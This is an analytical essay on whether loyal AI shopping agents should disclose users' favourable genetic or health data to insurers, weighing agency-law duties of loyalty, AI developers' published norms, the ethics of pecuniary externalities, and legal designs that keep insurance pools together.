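An applicant owes the insurer honest answers, but an agent also owes the applicant loyalty. Human agents have this duty by law, and many people who write about AI agents want a similar one for software. Such a duty would stop a shopping agent from favouring an insurer that pays its developer, but it wouldn't settle whether the agent should save its user $4,000 at the expense of strangers.

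### The duty of loyalty in law

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. No principal can give instructions for every situation in advance, so the law fills the gaps with a general duty to "act loyally for the principal's benefit", a standard wording that Kolt (2025) quotes in *Governing AI Agents*.

The duty of loyalty forbids self-dealing. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who has $10,000 to buy 100 widgets and finds them for $9,000. The agent can't bill the principal for $10,000 and keep the difference. A shopping agent would do something similar if it found the same coverage for $1,000 and $1,200 and chose the $1,200 policy because that insurer paid the agent's developer a commission.

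An agent must also keep the principal's information confidential. *Designing Loyalty*, an issue brief from Stanford University (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), explains that a lawyer who uses information from one client to help another breaches this duty, even if the first client loses nothing. A principal can't authorise an agent to break the law, so loyalty doesn't excuse a false answer about diabetes.

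*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that chatbots have no fiduciary duty to their users, meaning no legal duty to put the user's interests first. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts will create one, so they want legislators to impose it on the companies that develop and deploy AI agents. The agent itself couldn't bear the duty, since it isn't a legal person and has no money to pay damages.

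Under their proposal, companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and couldn't steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that harm the users. Companies would need the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services. They could use the data an agent gathers only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses.

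The limit on data could matter a lot in insurance, because a developer would need its users' informed consent before studying their purchases to learn which test results lower the price.

The closest thing to such a law in the US Congress is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June 2026. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that it would forbid agents from acting at the user's expense to benefit the companies that run them.

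### Where the duty runs out

All of this concerns conflicts between users and the agents or companies that serve them. But in the four-group example, D can lose $6,000 without any such conflict, because agents that earn no commission, keep their users' secrets and never lie can still send good results to insurers.

Agency law does protect one outsider, the third party with whom the agent does business. Riedl and Desai want AI agents to disclose whom they represent, partly so that the seller, here the insurer, can judge whether the buyer can pay. This rule doesn't protect a member of D, who has no part in the transaction.

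Loyalty also limits what an agent may do for D on its own initiative. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that is supposed to buy a phonograph for under $500. It finds two identical ones and buys the more expensive, because that seller has promised to help end animal cruelty and the agent's developer trained it to favor that cause. The buyer pays extra for a cause they didn't choose. Riedl and Desai consider the agent's choice disloyal, and think an agent should be loyal unless that would break the law.

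The legal scholar Deborah DeMott, whom Kolt quotes, says an agent may not exploit gaps in its instructions to benefit a third party unless the principal consents. So if a user simply asks for critical-illness cover, an agent that secretly withholds a good result to help D breaches the duty a human agent would have. If the user knows what they will lose by this and agrees, there is no breach.

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues that people should have "agent advocates" that act only for them, instead of agents that serve companies like Amazon or Google. The paper admits that advocates don't address collective action problems, where each person's sensible choice leaves the group worse off, but says they don't necessarily worsen these problems. In insurance they probably would, because an advocate devoted to its user would be especially good at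 finding and sending favourable data. But the paper also suggests that advocates could help coordinate users.

### Five readings and four cases

Loyalty to the user could mean at least five things when an agent decides what to show an insurer. All of them rule out lying and secret commissions.

- Lowest premium now: the agent does whatever gives the user the lowest premium today for the cover they want.
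- Lifetime interest: the agent does whatever leaves the user best off over their whole life, allowing for future premiums, the chance of becoming high-risk, and what insurers may later do with the data.
- Considered wishes: the agent does what the user decides after learning the price with and without the record, what the record reveals, and who else will pay.
- Duties to others: the agent serves the user's interest unless this would breach a duty to someone else, which may include a duty to give some weight to other people's losses.
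- Fairness among users: the agent follows the disclosure rule that people would choose if they had an equal chance of being any of the developer's users.

The differences appear in these cases. A user in group A can save $4,000 by leaving the pool, where the price is $5,000. A user in group C gains nothing by disclosing at that price, but would save $3,000 once groups A and B had disclosed and the price without disclosure had risen to $8,000. Another user in group A asks the agent to protect the pool.

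In the last case, two siblings have a mother who carries a BRCA1 variant. One tested negative for the variant, and the other, a sister, inherited it. Both use agents that run on the same model. As in the earlier example of 1,000 applicants with a parent who carries a variant, each sibling pays $6,000 based on family history. The fair premium is $3,000 for the sibling who tested negative and $9,000 for the sister who inherited the variant.

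| Reading | User in A | User in C | User who wants to protect the pool | Sibling with the clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest premium now | Send the record | No answer at $5,000, send at $8,000 | Send it anyway | Send it |
| Lifetime interest | Send it, and look for a long policy | Send it if the saving outweighs later risks | Advise the user to send it | Send it, and look for a long policy |
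| Considered wishes | Ask | Keep it private, and ask if the price rises | Stay silent, once the user knows the cost | Ask, and suggest talking to the sister |
| Duties to others | Usually send it | Usually send it at $8,000 | Stay silent | Send it, but protect the sister's privacy |
| Fairness among users | Stay silent | Stay silent | Stay silent | Stay silent, if everyone in the same position does |

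### The lowest premium now

The advantage of this reading is that a user or an auditor can compare the quotes to check whether the agent has followed it. This leaves the agent little room to favour its developer's partners.

But even in ordinary agency law, a loyal agent may sometimes pay more than the lowest price. Riedl and Desai describe an agent who may spend up to $100 to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. Choosing a $95 courier over a $75 postal service would probably be reasonable if the post had been unreliable lately.

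The reading also gives no weight to privacy. If the price without disclosure is $5,000, a user in C pays the same either way, so the price gives the agent no reason to keep the record private. If it is $8,000, the agent would send the record to save the user $3,000, but it would also send it if the saving were only $5.

A user who wants to protect the pool is an even harder case for this reading. An agent that sends the record against that user's instructions is no longer under the user's control, and that control is part of the legal definition of an agent. Seeking the lowest premium may be a sensible default for users who have said nothing else, but loyalty can't mean only that.

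### The user's interest over a lifetime

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes a document describing how it wants Claude to behave. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to consider "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests" (quoted in Dataconomy, 2026).

In insurance, this could change which policy the agent buys. Suppose a user in A wants cover for twenty years and has a 20% chance of belonging to D by the time ten years have passed. One insurer sells ten years of cover for $1,000, after which the user must apply again and pay either $1,000 or $11,000. Another sells all twenty years now for $4,000. Leaving out interest and the few people who claim in the first ten years, the average cost is the same:

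$1,000 + 0.8 × $1,000 + 0.2 × $11,000 = $4,000

An agent looking for the lowest current premium would choose the ten-year policy. But for someone with $30,000 and logarithmic utility, the twenty-year policy is worth about $368 more, because it removes the risk of an $11,000 premium. The agent still has to send the record to get either price.

Someone in A who might one day be in D gains almost nothing by staying silent to keep the pool together. One person's silence lowers everyone else's premium by only about a dollar, so with a 20% chance of needing the pool later, the user would give up $4,000 now for a benefit worth about 20 cents. The study by Handel and colleagues suggests that young people would pay a lot to have everyone charged the same price, but an agent acting for one person can't buy that. The lifetime reading therefore gives users a reason to support a law that keeps pools together,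 but not to stay silent on their own.

The reading can also make an agent paternalistic. The agent might decide that a user who wants to protect the pool will regret losing $4,000, and send the record for the user's own good. Anthropic's document tends to discourage this, since it also tells Claude to "treat users like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them", according to The Decoder.

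### The user's considered wishes

OpenAI's equivalent document is its Model Spec. In the current version, from October 29, 2026, OpenAI asks its models to be faithful to what people intend, avoid causing harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to choose for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants models to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

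The Spec comes close to the considered-wishes reading. In the passages Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help them reflect, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. An agent for someone in A should therefore ask before sending the record, even if it is almost sure the user will say yes.

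For someone in C, the natural default is privacy. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example from the new Spec in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing a restaurant. ChatGPT shouldn't mention the user's pregnancy, which it knows about from another conversation. Similarly, while the pooled premium is $5,000, the agent can do what a user in C asked without revealing their medical record. At $8,000 there is a reason to reveal it, and the user has to decide whether their privacy is worth $3,000.

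This reading best handles the user who wants to protect the pool, but the agent should first explain what staying silent would do. It would cost the user $4,000 and save the other 3,999 people about a dollar each. Only about a quarter of that money would go to D, because the rest of A, B and C would benefit too. A user who mainly wants to help D could take the discount and give the $4,000 to someone in D.

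The user also has to buy the policy at $5,000, or the pool loses a low-risk member anyway.

Some users will still want to stay silent, and a loyal agent should follow that instruction whether or not doing so keeps the insurance pool viable. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users of its personal agents, dots, can already set lasting preferences called Custom Rules. A user might write a rule that the agent must never send genetic results to an insurer.

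A weakness of this reading is that the agent's explanation can influence the user's decision. "Staying silent will cost you $4,000" and "sending this will make other people pay $4,000 more" are both true, but users would probably respond to them differently. A developer that earns a commission on each sale could choose whichever wording sells more policies. An agent could try to avoid the problem by predicting what its user would want, but the study by Guo and colleagues suggests that it would often be wrong.

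Under this reading, D also has no protection except other people's generosity. Most users in A would probably take the $4,000, and few could be blamed for it.

### Service limited by duties to others

*AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) calls an AI system loyal if its designers minimise and reveal conflicts of interest and put users' interests first. The paper discusses an objection from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. He imagines a user who has a wedding anniversary dinner on the same evening as a dinner with the secretary-general, who is flying in for it. The user's AI assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. This would be an outrageous thing to do to everyone on board, even if it were legal.

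Aguirre and colleagues reply that a truly loyal assistant would reflect its user's values, and most users wouldn't want to do this to the other passengers. They suggest letting users set how much weight the assistant gives to other people's interests, with a required minimum above zero.

Surprisingly, a minimum weight does little for D. Suppose an agent discloses only if

G > w × L

where G is the user's gain, L is the total loss to everyone else, and w is the weight on other people's losses. As long as everyone stays insured, disclosure only moves money between people, so G equals L. The user in A gains $4,000 and the others lose $4,000 between them. The user in C, at a no-disclosure price of $8,000, gains $3,000 and the others lose $3,000. For any weight below 1, the agent sends the record.

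The answer can change if the agent also considers how much the money matters to each person. Suppose the user in A has $150,000, everyone else has $30,000, and everyone has logarithmic utility. The others' loss then matters nearly six times as much as the user's gain, and the agent should stay silent if w is above about 0.17. But if the user has only $15,000, the agent should disclose even if it cares about strangers as much as about its user. To take this into account, the agent would need to know how rich the other people in the pool are, which it normally can't find out.

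Disclosing a good result also differs morally from delaying a plane. The passengers had a right not to have a stranger interfere with their flight. D has a similar complaint only if A owed D the subsidy, and supporters of actuarial fairness and supporters of solidarity disagree about whether A did. A developer that builds a duty to D into its agents has taken a side in that dispute.

The sister has a stronger claim, because the report contains information about her family. It would reveal the mother's variant to an insurer that didn't already know about it. If the insurer did know, a clean result for one child wouldn't change the other's chance of having inherited it. Leaving out relatives' names and talking to the sister first would be little trouble for the user, so this duty is much easier to defend than one that costs $4,000.

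AI developers have published norms along these lines, but only in general terms. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says the company wants Claude to be helpful to the people it works for "as well as to society". OpenAI asks its models to consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions and the circumstances of those affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A higher premium for D is foreseeable if all agents disclose, but these principles don't settle whether an agent should count it as a harm, or how much avoiding it should cost the user.

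OpenAI's October update made controlling and communicating side effects a user-level principle, which users can explicitly set aside. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports that when he consulted an AI model, its answer was that the change made no practical difference. If D's higher premium counts as a side effect, a user in A could apparently tell the agent to ignore it.

### Fairness among a developer's users

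One user's disclosure costs each stranger about a dollar. But a developer that trains its model to disclose makes that choice for all its users. If it serves all four groups, its decision costs each member of group D $6,000. The developer can foresee this even if no single user would notice, and that is the best argument for judging its policy as a whole.

In the earlier calculation, people who don't yet know their group would rather pay $5,000 for certain than face the four separate premiums. So if a developer serves everyone, and fairness means choosing what people would choose before knowing their group, all its agents should keep their users' records private. The same reasoning applies to people with a carrier parent. Before taking the test, someone with $30,000 and logarithmic utility would pay up to about $188 extra to be charged $6,000 for certain instead of either $3,000 or $9,000.

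Silence is fair only as part of a rule that thousands of other people also follow. Suppose the agent for the sibling with the clean result stays silent to be fair to the sister, and the other applicants also stay silent. The siblings then pay a total of $12,000. If the agent discloses, one pays $3,000 and the other about $6,003, so they save $2,997, which they could share. If only these two users are considered, treating them fairly would therefore mean disclosing.

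A fairness rule is also hard to reconcile with the legal duty of loyalty. The user in A would pay $4,000 extra for the benefit of the developer's other customers, and might never find out. By DeMott's standard, the agent would need the user's consent. If the agent reads the sister's file and then decides not to send her sibling's report, it has also used one user's information to benefit another, like the lawyer in Genasci Smith and colleagues' example. A general rule that the developer publishes in advance avoids this second problem, because the agent can follow it without looking at anyone else's file.

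Kapoor and colleagues want agents to run on the user's own device or in a private cloud, which would prevent a developer from comparing its users' files. The developer could still build in a general rule, but users who controlled their own agents might be able to remove it.

Treating a developer's own users equally can also hurt other applicants. Suppose a developer has 1,000 of the 4,000 applicants as users, and they are healthier than average, with 500 from A, 300 from B, 150 from C and 50 from D. Their average fair premium is $2,700. If the developer can prove this to an insurer and negotiate one price for all of them, even its users in D pay only $2,700. But moving these users into a healthier pool raises the price for the other 3,000 applicants, including people in D who use a different agent, from $5,000 to about $5,767 each.

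People without any agent could lose the most. If a tenth of each group had no agent and sent nothing, while everyone else's agent sent good results, the no-disclosure price would be $9,154. A member of A without an agent would pay that instead of $1,000. The European Union's AI Act does little about this kind of inequality. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act does not adequately address how society shares the benefits of AI agents or whether the agents' decisions are fair.

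## Who could keep a pool together: one agent, one developer or the law

Group D would be better off if agents kept their users' favourable data private. The argument that they should do so has four premises:

1. Volunteering favourable data harms other people in the pool.
2. This harm is wrongful.
3. If the agent held the data back, the harm wouldn't happen.
4. The agent may make its user bear the cost of holding back.

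The argument fails if any of these claims is false. Philosophers mostly dispute whether the harm is wrongful, but the claim that restraint would work is easier to test with numbers, and it does badly when tested.

### Whether anyone is worse off

Disclosure can't harm D if the pool has already broken up and D is paying $11,000 anyway. Rees (2004), in *Medical Testing and Insurance Markets*, reaches the same conclusion for a market in which people know their own risk and insurers don't. If low-risk people in that market can prove with a test that their risk is low, they get full cover and high-risk people are no worse off.

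For polygenic risk, few buyers know their scores yet, so most pools are probably still intact and disclosure would harm D. Disclosure also affects people who lose no money, such as C, who has to hand over a medical record to keep paying $5,000 once A and B have disclosed. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Acemoglu and colleagues on a similar effect, data externalities, which can push down the price of information and lead platforms to collect too much of it.

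So the premise holds only in some markets. An agent can't tell whether it is in one of them from its user's file alone, because it would also need to know how much other buyers have learned about themselves.

### A harm passed on through prices

A member of A who leaves the pool harms D only by changing the price D pays. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, unlike the direct harm a factory does to people downstream when it poisons a river. Many philosophers think that pecuniary externalities wrong nobody, and Wilkinson quotes three of them in *Market harms and market benefits*. John Stuart Mill wrote that people who lose a competition have no right to be spared the loss. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined someone whose new lace-making machine lowers the value of a rival's handmade lace, and concluded that the inventor infringes no right. Ronald Dworkin compared people to swimmers in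 separate lanes, who may each try to win even though the others will then lose.

On this view, D never had a right to A's money. D paid $5,000 only because A had no way to prove a lower risk, and A takes nothing from D by proving it. *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities* likewise concludes that these effects are no cause for moral concern, unless someone finds a new argument that they are.

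The usual reason for tolerating such harms is that competition makes good use of resources. Endörfer (2021), in *Should market harms be an exception to the Harm Principle?*, describes Ann, whose only income comes from selling apples. A company ruins her by opening a stall beside hers with cheap pears, but her loss is no larger than what others gain, and protecting her would make the market less efficient. Endörfer doesn't think this is enough to exempt such harms from state intervention. *J.S. Mill and Market Harms*, a reply to him, argues that Mill also accepted that the state could in principle intervene, and favoured free trade because it generally had better results.

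If that is the defence, it is weakest where disclosure does the most harm. In an intact pool, everyone has full cover before and after disclosure, so disclosure moves $6,000 from D to A and B without better protecting anyone against illness. Where the pool has collapsed, disclosure brings people back into the market and takes nothing from D.

Disclosure can even waste money. The economist Friedman points out in *When a Pecuniary Externality Isn't* that if the person acting has arranged to share in the gains, the harm to everyone else becomes an ordinary externality, and that person may act even when the gain is smaller than the loss. A shopping agent is in this position because it acts for the user who gains. Suppose that proving membership of A takes $3,000 of tests. The agent should still recommend them if its user comes out $1,000 ahead, but if the other members lose $4,000, the group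 is $3,000 poorer.

Wilkinson thinks price harms are probably innocent when the stakes are low, the person causing the harm gains as much as the victim loses, and the victim is trying to do the same thing in return. One user's disclosure meets the first two conditions, because it costs each stranger almost nothing and saves the user as much as the others together lose. It fits the third less well, because people in D have no good result to send in. They would presumably send one if they had it, but without one they are hardly competing.

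His practical advice mostly concerns choices where the buyer is nearly indifferent, such as whether to have quinoa or wheat for dinner. By this reasoning, a user in C should stay silent while the pooled premium is $5,000, because disclosing would gain that user nothing. It is much harder to show that a user in A must give up $4,000.

### Heath's rule against exploiting market failures

The philosopher Joseph Heath offers a different test, which Endörfer and Larue (2022) sum up in *What's the Point of Efficiency?* as "Do not exploit market failures." He thinks people in business may compete hard because competition usually leads to efficient results, in which nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. But they must not profit from the conditions under which competition fails to do this. His theory is mainly about managers, so it applies more naturally to a developer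 than to its users.

Hidden information is a standard example of a market failure. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Heath's *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* lists reducing information asymmetries among his rules, and an agent does this when it sends an insurer a true and representative record. The people who exploit the failure are those who know they are in D and buy extra cover at the pooled price.

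But an efficient market would also let people insure against every risk they face, including the risk of turning out to be in D. Hardly anyone can buy that insurance, and until they can, the pool provides it. An agent that helps A leave is arguably exploiting a missing market, so Heath's rule can be used to argue for either side.

Endörfer and Larue argue that people in real markets can't know what a perfect market would do, so a duty to act as if one existed is too demanding. This general objection fits this case well, because to decide whether silence or disclosure was more efficient, an agent would have to know what the other applicants had learned about their risk and how many of them would drop their insurance.

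Endörfer and Larue also argue that the rule is too permissive even in a perfect market. In their version of the apple story, shoppers take to a new blue variety, and Ann, who grows red apples and has no savings, starves. Heath argues that competition as a whole does enough good to outweigh such losses. They answer that the market was efficient both before and after the change, so in this case no extra good offsets Ann's death. Blunden (2022), in *Between Market Failures and Justice Failures*, reports a related complaint by Abraham Singer that Heath gives managers no duties based on equality.

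Endörfer and Larue would forbid people from exploiting market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. A user in A costs each stranger well under a dollar and probably doesn't breach this rule. The case against a developer with millions of users is stronger, because it can foresee D's $6,000 loss.

### What one agent's silence achieves

In an intact pool of 10,000 people, with 2,500 in each group, a user in A who stays silent pays $5,000 instead of $1,000. If this user disclosed, the other 9,999 people would each pay about $5,000.40. Staying silent therefore costs the user $4,000 and saves each of the others about $0.40.

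The silence can affect premiums even though insurers don't change their quotes by forty cents. Wilkinson makes a similar point with the example of a farmer who sells apples. Most extra purchases don't affect the price, but one may convince the farmer that demand has risen, and then every later customer pays more. In the same way, one more healthy member will usually make no difference to the premium but might change the outcome of the insurer's next review. Averaged over all the possibilities, the others still save $4,000 between them, but that benefit doesn't keep the pool together.

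Staying silent costs the user in A even more if everyone else has disclosed. The user would then share a price with the 2,500 members of D and pay about $10,996, which is nearly $10,000 too much. Each member of D would save about $4.

Staying silent therefore gets more expensive as fewer people do it. An agent that did so on principle would cost its user $4,000 while the pool was intact and $10,000 once there was no pool left to protect.

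### What one developer's rule achieves

A developer can do more, because it decides for many users at once. Suppose it serves 40% of every group, or 4,000 of the 10,000 people, and bars its agents from volunteering health data. Everyone else discloses when it pays. The other developers' users in A, B and C then send in their records, and their 1,500 users in D stay silent along with this developer's 4,000. The no-disclosure price settles at

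(4,000 × $5,000 + 1,500 × $11,000) ÷ 5,500 ≈ $6,640

Without the rule, each member of D would pay $11,000, so the rule saves each of them about $4,360. The developer's users in A cover this by paying about $5,640 more than their fair premium, those in B about $3,640 more, and those in C about $1,640 more.

If the developer serves a share s of every group, the price is

(11,000 + 9,000s) ÷ (1 + 3s)

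| Developer's share of each group | No-disclosure price | Excess paid by its users in A | Saving for everyone in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9,150 | $8,150 | $1,850 |
| 20% | $8,000 | $7,000 | $3,000 |
| 40% | $6,640 | $5,640 | $4,360 |
| 80% | $5,350 | $4,350 | $5,650 |

A small developer therefore asks the most of its users and does the least for D.

The developer's 4,000 users have average expected claims of $5,000 but pay $6,640 each. Together they overpay by about $6.5 million, all of which goes to people in D who use other agents. This weakens the defense that the rule is fair among the developer's own users because those in A help those in D.

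They wouldn't choose this rule even before knowing their groups. For someone with $30,000 and logarithmic utility, the risk of being charged any one of the four separate premiums is as bad as paying $5,305 for certain, and the rule costs that person $6,640. The rule becomes worth accepting only if the developer serves more than about 82% of the market. That threshold is about 57% for someone with $15,000 and 97% for someone with $150,000.

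The rule would also be hard to sustain. Users in A can save $5,640 by moving to an agent that sends their records. When they do, the price rises for those who remain, and B has more reason to follow:

| Users who stay with the developer | No-disclosure price | Next group to leave | Its gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | $6,640 | A | $5,640 |
| B, C and D | $7,890 | B | $4,890 |
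| C and D | $9,290 | C | $4,290 |
| D | $11,000 | none | $0 |

This is disclosure unraveling again, except that customers leave the developer instead of sending in data. They may not even need to leave, because the rule binds the agent and not the user, who can still email a laboratory report to the insurer.

### Whether users could agree to it

A developer that applied the rule secretly would breach the loyalty a human agent owes, and it might also break consumer law. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considers an AI agent likely to be unlawful if it steers or misleads consumers against their economic interests, according to Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), a law firm's summary. Failing to mention a $4,000 saving could well count as doing so. British regulators are still working out how existing law covers such software. Four of them published a joint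 statement on personal agents on 30 October 2026, which the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* refers to.

Open consent would answer this objection but weaken the rule. If users can opt out at any time, those with good results will do so when they see the price. If they can't, the developer has to hold them to a promise after they learn that breaking it is worth thousands of dollars. A promise made before anyone knew which group they were in would be fairer, but then the developer would in effect be selling insurance.

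A more hopeful argument for agents that don't follow their users' interests exactly comes from work by Dai and Koh, described in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025). In that work, gaps between what people prefer and what their agents choose can lower market prices enough to leave consumers better off despite the agents' mistakes. A user might therefore accept a slightly disloyal agent if everyone else's agent was disloyal too. In an insurance pool, though, the lower price for D comes from a higher one for A, so someone who already knows they are in A pays more and gets nothing in return.

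### Agreements between developers

The developers could try to stop users from switching by agreeing to adopt the same rule. In the United States this agreement would probably be illegal under FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists, in which the Supreme Court ruled against dentists who had agreed to withhold x-rays from insurers.

In the 1970s, dental insurers wanted to pay only for the cheapest adequate treatment, so they asked dentists to send x-rays with their patients' claims. A group of Indiana dentists agreed to refuse. The group had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around Anderson, and insurers there had to send someone to look at the x-rays. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously found the agreement an unreasonable restraint of trade. Without it, the dentists would have competed for patients partly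 by cooperating with the patients' insurers.

Developers that agreed to withhold health records would be doing much the same. Their motives might be better, since one of the dentists' leaders had said that "the name of the game is money", but the Court wasn't persuaded by the dentists' argument that they were protecting patients from bad decisions by insurers. It also didn't require proof that the agreement had made dental care more expensive. The dentists claimed that Indiana's policy was against giving x-rays to insurers, but the Court replied that a private agreement in line with state policy is exempt only if the state actually supervises it. So developers could probably coordinate in this way only under a public scheme.

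A single developer's rule isn't an agreement between competitors, so it is legally safer. In Britain, the CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) warns that rivals can collude through a shared algorithm or data hub without speaking to each other, and that fines can reach 10% of a company's turnover. The guidance is about sellers' prices, so it only roughly indicates how the CMA would treat agents that act for buyers.

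The CMA also cites simulations in which AI pricing agents ended up charging more than a competitive price. Buyers' agents seem unlikely to end up jointly staying silent in the same way. A seller that undercuts its rivals can expect them to notice and retaliate, but nobody would notice, let alone punish, one user in A who sent in a test result.

### Forbidding insurers to use volunteered data

A law can keep a pool together where a developer fails, because users can't escape the law by switching agents. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) warns that fully rational agents could thin some markets through adverse selection. In its simulations, the same agents gained or lost depending on the market's rules.

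The most direct rule forbids insurers from using favourable data even when an applicant offers it, as France does for genetic results. Applicants then gain nothing by sharing the data, so insurers can't infer from an applicant's silence that the data is unfavourable. A loyal agent keeps the data private, because sharing it would only reduce its user's privacy.

The ban can fail because the agent should still tell a user in A that $5,000 is a poor price for their risk. The calculations by Azevedo and colleagues cover this situation, in which buyers know their polygenic indexes and insurers may not use them. Friedman, in *How Knowing More Can Make Us Worse Off*, thinks that once people can take a test for a bad heart, making insurers charge everyone the same price is even worse than letting insurers ask for the result.

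A ban on one kind of data may also be only partly effective. Swedloff (2020), in *The New Regulatory Imperative for Insurance*, explains that an algorithm told to ignore a characteristic can find a combination of other facts that predicts it. If insurers can't use genetic results, they could offer discounts for exercise records or blood tests instead. A wider ban would prevent this but would also stop people from correcting mistakes, so the user in the opening case would go on paying extra for a BRCA1 variant they don't have. Tiller's compromise, which lets good results cancel a surcharge but not earn a discount, avoids that injustice but allows some unraveling among people with a family history.

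### Compulsory cover and risk adjustment

The law can require people to stay in a pool if they could otherwise leave in response to a single price. Rees notes that the law must then regulate the amount of cover as well as the premium. Otherwise low-risk people buy less than full cover, high-risk people buy more, and the insurers expect to go bankrupt.

Insurers also need a reason not to chase the healthiest customers. Suppose everyone has to buy the same policy for $5,000. One insurer has attracted only A and B, whose claims average $2,000, and another has only C and D, whose claims average $8,000. The first makes $3,000 on each customer and the second loses $3,000. Under risk adjustment, the insurer with healthier customers pays the other $3,000 per customer, so neither gains by avoiding D. In the Netherlands, residents have to buy basic health insurance, an insurer can't charge a sick person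 more for the same policy, and a central fund compensates insurers whose customers are likely to be expensive.

Under such a system, a loyal agent has no discount to pursue, so it can compare insurers on service. Insurers may instead ask it for the user's diagnoses, because they receive more money for customers whose records show more illness. The user should decide whether to share those diagnoses, as with any other record.

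The main cost falls on people in A, who must pay $5,000 for cover they may value at no more than $1,500. Requiring this is easier to justify for medical care than for a lump-sum policy that most people in Britain do without.

Rees suggests another way to share the burden. Insurers could charge everyone a fair premium, while the government taxed low-risk policies and subsidised high-risk ones. A tax of $4,000 on A's policy and $2,000 on B's would pay for a $6,000 subsidy on D's, and all four groups would pay $5,000. Halving the taxes and the subsidy would leave A paying $3,000, B $4,000, C $5,000 and D $8,000. Agents could then disclose freely without undoing the transfer.

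This also requires the government to make people buy insurance, or to tax those who don't. Otherwise, if people in A and B would give up insurance that cost more than 1.5 times their fair premium, the government could take only $500 from each policy in A and $1,500 from each in B. That would lower D's premium to $9,000.

### Limits by sum insured

The law can stop insurers from using certain data for policies up to a set amount and let them use it above that. In Germany, life insurers can use genetic test results only for policies over €300,000. The limit is meant to let a person with a bad result protect their family, but not use secret knowledge of it to buy a very large policy.

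A lot depends on how policies above the threshold are priced. Suppose the threshold is $50,000 and insurers may use the data for the whole of any larger policy. A member of A can buy $50,000 of cover at the pooled price of $2,500, or show a good result and buy $100,000 of cover for $1,000. A loyal agent would choose the larger policy even if its user wanted only the smaller one. Members of A, and then of B, would stop buying small policies. The remaining buyers would have higher risks, so the pooled price would rise.

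The law could instead apply the pooled price to everyone's first $50,000 of cover and let insurers use data only to price the rest. For $100,000 of cover, A would then pay $2,500 plus $500, and D would pay $2,500 plus $5,500. These totals of $3,000 and $8,000 are the same as under the half-sized tax. But buying the first layer would have to be a condition of getting the second, because otherwise A would skip the first.

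Another problem is that agents can split one large policy into several small ones. A loyal agent for a user in D would do this wherever it was legal and no insurer asked a question that required the user to mention the other policies. To prevent this, the law would have to count all of a person's cover together.

### Long contracts with guaranteed renewal

A long contract protects people against changes in their health after they buy. In the earlier example, a user in A has a 20% chance of being in D in ten years. Ten years of cover costs $1,000 now, and the next ten will cost either $1,000 or $11,000. An insurer could promise to renew at a fixed price whatever happened.

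The insurer can keep the promise only if customers pay most of its cost at the start. If it charged $2,000 for each decade, the 80% who stayed healthy would leave after ten years for a rival that charged $1,000. The insurer would be left with members of D who paid $2,000 and had expected claims of $11,000. If it charges $3,000 for the first decade and $1,000 for the second, nobody has a reason to leave, because no rival can profitably offer less than $1,000.

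Roughly speaking, German private health insurers assess customers' health when they join and can't later charge an individual more for falling ill. Part of the early premiums goes into a reserve for old age. But customers who leave can lose some of what they have paid in, and anyone who has become ill can't easily move to a better insurer.

The economist John Cochrane proposed a way around this, which *Genetic Insurance* (Tabarrok, 2024) describes as insurance against changes in the cost of insurance. The user in A would pay $1,000 for ten years of cover and another $2,000 for a policy that pays $10,000 if they move into D. The total is still $3,000, but a user whose health gets worse can use the money to buy cover from any insurer.

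Either contract lets A's agent disclose a good result at the start and still protects A against later bad news. The agent should look for one early and shouldn't cancel it to save a little money elsewhere. But paying $3,000 instead of $1,000 at the start is hard for people with little money, and a long contract doesn't help someone who is already in D when they first apply.

### Insurance bought before a test

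Cochrane generalised an idea that Tabarrok proposed in 1994 for genetic tests alone. A person would buy insurance against a bad result before taking a test. In the four-group example, someone who doesn't know their group could pay $4,000 for a policy that pays nothing if they turn out to be in A, $2,000 for B, $4,000 for C and $10,000 for D. After the test they disclose the result and pay their fair premium, so their total cost after the payout is $5,000 whatever the result.

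This solves the conflict between users more neatly than silence does. Insurers can use every result, A's agent sends the record, and D receives enough money to pay the higher premium. People also have no financial reason to avoid a test that could help them. In Rees's example, 10% of people have a 50% chance of losing €100,000 and everyone else has a 1% chance, so the pooled premium is €5,900. If people who test positive can halve their risk with a €10,000 treatment, insurance that covers both the treatment and the later premium would cost only €4,400.

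People have to buy the policy before they know anything about their risk, but Rees thinks family history will usually give them some idea. Applicants with a parent who carries a harmful variant will pay $3,000 or $9,000 for their insurance, depending on what they inherited. An insurer that knows about the parent would charge them $3,000 for a policy that pays $6,000 after a bad result, so their total would be $6,000 either way. Someone from a family without the variant pays $3,000 for insurance and doesn't need the policy. If the insurer doesn't know about the parent, the people most likely to test positive will be the keenest to buy.

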